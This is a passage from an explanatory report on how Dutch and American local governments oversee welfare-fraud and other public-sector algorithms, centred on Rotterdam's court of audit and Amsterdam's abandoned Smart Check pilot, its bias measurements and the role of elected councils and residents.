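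Council members can judge some of these inputs without any tests. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, had a commission of experts advise on welfare profiling. The commission thought cities should not use inputs such as gender, postcode, ADHD, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness. The advice isn't binding, but anyone can read it and compare it with the inputs their own city uses.

### The second audit

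In 2022 the council adopted its first rules on algorithms, and outside experts in law, government and engineering began advising the city. The council then asked the court of audit to look again. Gemeente.nu reports that the second audit, published in 2024, was milder but found more than 60 algorithms that might be risky. In September 2024 the city's public register listed only 20 algorithms, eight of them high-risk.

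The auditors' main criticism was that staff were making ethical choices that belonged to politicians. Marjolein van Asselt, director of the court of audit, told the council that elected members had to set the limits within which staff develop AI. The executive had also not kept its promise to involve residents. Its reply, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoening toezegging ‘Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam-kleur bekennen’* (2024), proposed a guided session in which council members could settle the values behind the rules. The executive has also asked the council to adopt revised rules, in a proposal that cites the auditors' report (Gemeente Rotterdam).

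### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Unlike Rotterdam's model, which scored people already on welfare, Smart Check scored new applications. It was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and savings of €2.4 million a year.

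The designers chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or postcode. The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project.

Staff then tested the model on about a year of real applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports separately analyzed the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

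| Measure, in percent | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| All applicants whom it flagged by mistake | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Applicants with nothing wrong whom it flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Flagged applicants with nothing wrong | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality, but the last suggests bias against the Dutch. As at the Ontario college, no adjustment can equalize every measure. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted mistaken investigations to burden each group equally. The choice was reasonable but political, and staff made it before the elected council knew the project existed.

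By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to flag non-Western applicants by mistake as Western ones. To correct this, staff retrained it with more weight on past cases of Western applicants who had made errors and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight on the opposite cases. The gap nearly vanished. But the model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and after the correction that gap grew, which the city had not checked for.

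### The Participation Council says stop

Smart Check's designers also consulted the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on work and income. At the end of 2021, staff explained the model's purpose, its data and the bias tests. In March 2022, the members advised stopping the project, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site.

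They objected to year of birth as an input because they considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Staff removed age and other inputs, took more care to show that they were using the data responsibly, and went ahead.

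Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the journalists. If he was right, their overall verdict was weak evidence about this model. But their reasons were specific enough to check. By reading the list of inputs, they had arrived at an objection to year of birth that resembled the Rotterdam auditors' point about low literacy.

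They were also right about democratic control. City council members first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a first-term member and university researcher, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. The Participation Council had advised the city a year earlier. If the city had been required to send that advice to the city council too, its members would have had time to debate the project before staff built the final version.

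### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigations now had consequences for applicants. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

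Amsterdam's own account is more favorable than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, while the test for bias was inconclusive. City staff had run the journalists' tests on the confidential records and given them the totals, so both accounts probably rely on much the same data. An evaluator independent of the city could have settled which was right.

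Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cutoff was part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers in ordinary years flagged about 7 percent of people. A cutoff suited to the training data would therefore flag too many real applicants. Raising it would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the difference may have been due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of men and 18.3 percent of women, a rate 22 percent higher for women, and half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 13. With 4,800 applicants, it would do so only about one time in 460. The pilot was probably too short to show whether the model discriminated, which is roughly what the city concluded.

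In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the Smart Check pilot. Members of two parties asked for a technical session on how the model worked and how to judge bias. It took place the following March, so members were best informed about Smart Check after the pilot had ended. In April 2024 the council agreed with his decision.

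### The case for continuing

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Their best argument was that caseworkers were biased too. Staff tested the caseworkers' decisions for comparison and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process," with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

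It is fairer to compare the model with caseworkers than with perfection, but the pilot did not allow that comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening while it ran. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to caseworkers, it would have learned which method made more mistakes and about whom. Another year without that change would have measured the model's bias more precisely, but would not have shown whether the model was better than caseworkers.

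Opponents doubted that more testing would help. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, pointed out that correcting for migrants in general could leave migrant women worse off, and correcting for migrant women could miss those in certain neighborhoods. Shortly before the alderman stopped the project, de Zwart recommended stopping it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the existing system of caseworkers discriminatory too.

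The project cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and nobody had told the city council the total. IJmker wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who meet residents in person. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions but has postponed it several times. The council could have made its April 2024 agreement conditional on a date for that report.

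### What auditors and residents each added

Rotterdam's auditors could demand answers, and the executive had to respond. They found that the city did not know what its model did. They left open whether a city should choose people for investigation by their characteristics at all, and in 2024 they told the politicians to settle that question. Amsterdam's welfare recipients and advocates began with it. They knew how an investigation affects someone who is short of money. Staff could not resolve their objections with a better bias score, because they objected to the purpose as well as the errors.

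City staff in Amsterdam measured how often the city's model was wrong, and journalists partly did the same in Rotterdam. Neither the auditors nor the residents did. An elected council would also need someone it trusts to measure errors, and auditors are better placed than residents to do this because they can see confidential records.

Amsterdam's residents gave their advice a year before the pilot, while Rotterdam's auditors reported four years after their city's model went into use. But the auditors were still there in 2024 to check what had changed. Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council that year, so the people who had raised the objections have no permanent body through which to ask about the postponed report. Amsterdam also has a court of audit, which examined the city's algorithms in 2023. In its response, the executive argued against banning algorithms, citing parking checks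 and early help with debts (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

### Audit offices for smaller councils

Few small towns could pay for an office like Rotterdam's, but they can share one. Rotterdam's court of audit has the same address and telephone number as those of four neighboring municipalities (Rekenkamer Rotterdam). Leiden and the smaller Leiderdorp also had a joint audit committee, whose work *Een goed rapport is pas het halve werk* evaluates (Rekenkamercommissie Leiden-Leiderdorp, 2021). If examining one system took eight weeks, one auditor could examine a system in each of five towns every year. Zwartewaterland instead chose to have its own audit office, with a sounding board of council members (Gemeente Zwartewaterland, 2024).

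A small office can also borrow audit methods. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) recommends that agencies put their agreements with outside suppliers in writing, monitor whether suppliers keep them, and check regularly for bias. Amsterdam's staff used the national auditors' framework for Smart Check, as they note in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The framework did not prevent the reversed bias, but it gives a town without data scientists a list of things to ask for.

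American lay bodies more often depend on auditors at a higher level of government. New York's state comptroller, an elected official, audits local governments and school districts. In Lockport, the comptroller's staff examined the bidding but not whether the software worked. New York City's own comptroller never tested the reading tutor he opposed.

The state comptroller has since begun auditing the oversight of AI. An April 2025 audit of four state agencies found the state's guidance on AI inadequate. A second, in December 2025, examined how New York City enforced its rule that employers must have automated hiring software audited for bias. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 apparent violations. The city had relied mainly on complaints, and few applicants complained because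 they seldom know that software has rejected them. Checking a company's website for a published audit takes no technical training, and a school board could ask its own auditor to check vendors' promises the same way.

Some evidence suggests that councils act on auditors' recommendations. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *doorwerken aan wijkteams* (2025) follows up a 2018 report on the city's neighborhood care teams. The council had adopted all 11 recommendations, with small changes, and the city had fully carried out eight. But the auditors were judging the effect of their own work, and care teams are more familiar to council members than software. The city also could not show that it had made some of the most important improvements, such as cutting the teams' paperwork and reducing staff turnover (Rekenkamer Rotterdam (2025)).

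The record on algorithms is weaker. Rotterdam's executive accepted every recommendation in 2021, but its register was still incomplete three years later. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) found that Utrecht had rules for responsible algorithm use but that staff did not always follow them. An accompanying summary, Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), attributes this partly to staff often not following up on risks and to the council hearing about algorithms only in broad terms. Council members could require an annual list of the auditors' open recommendations, naming the official responsible for each. They would need no expertise to see which ones reappeared the next year.
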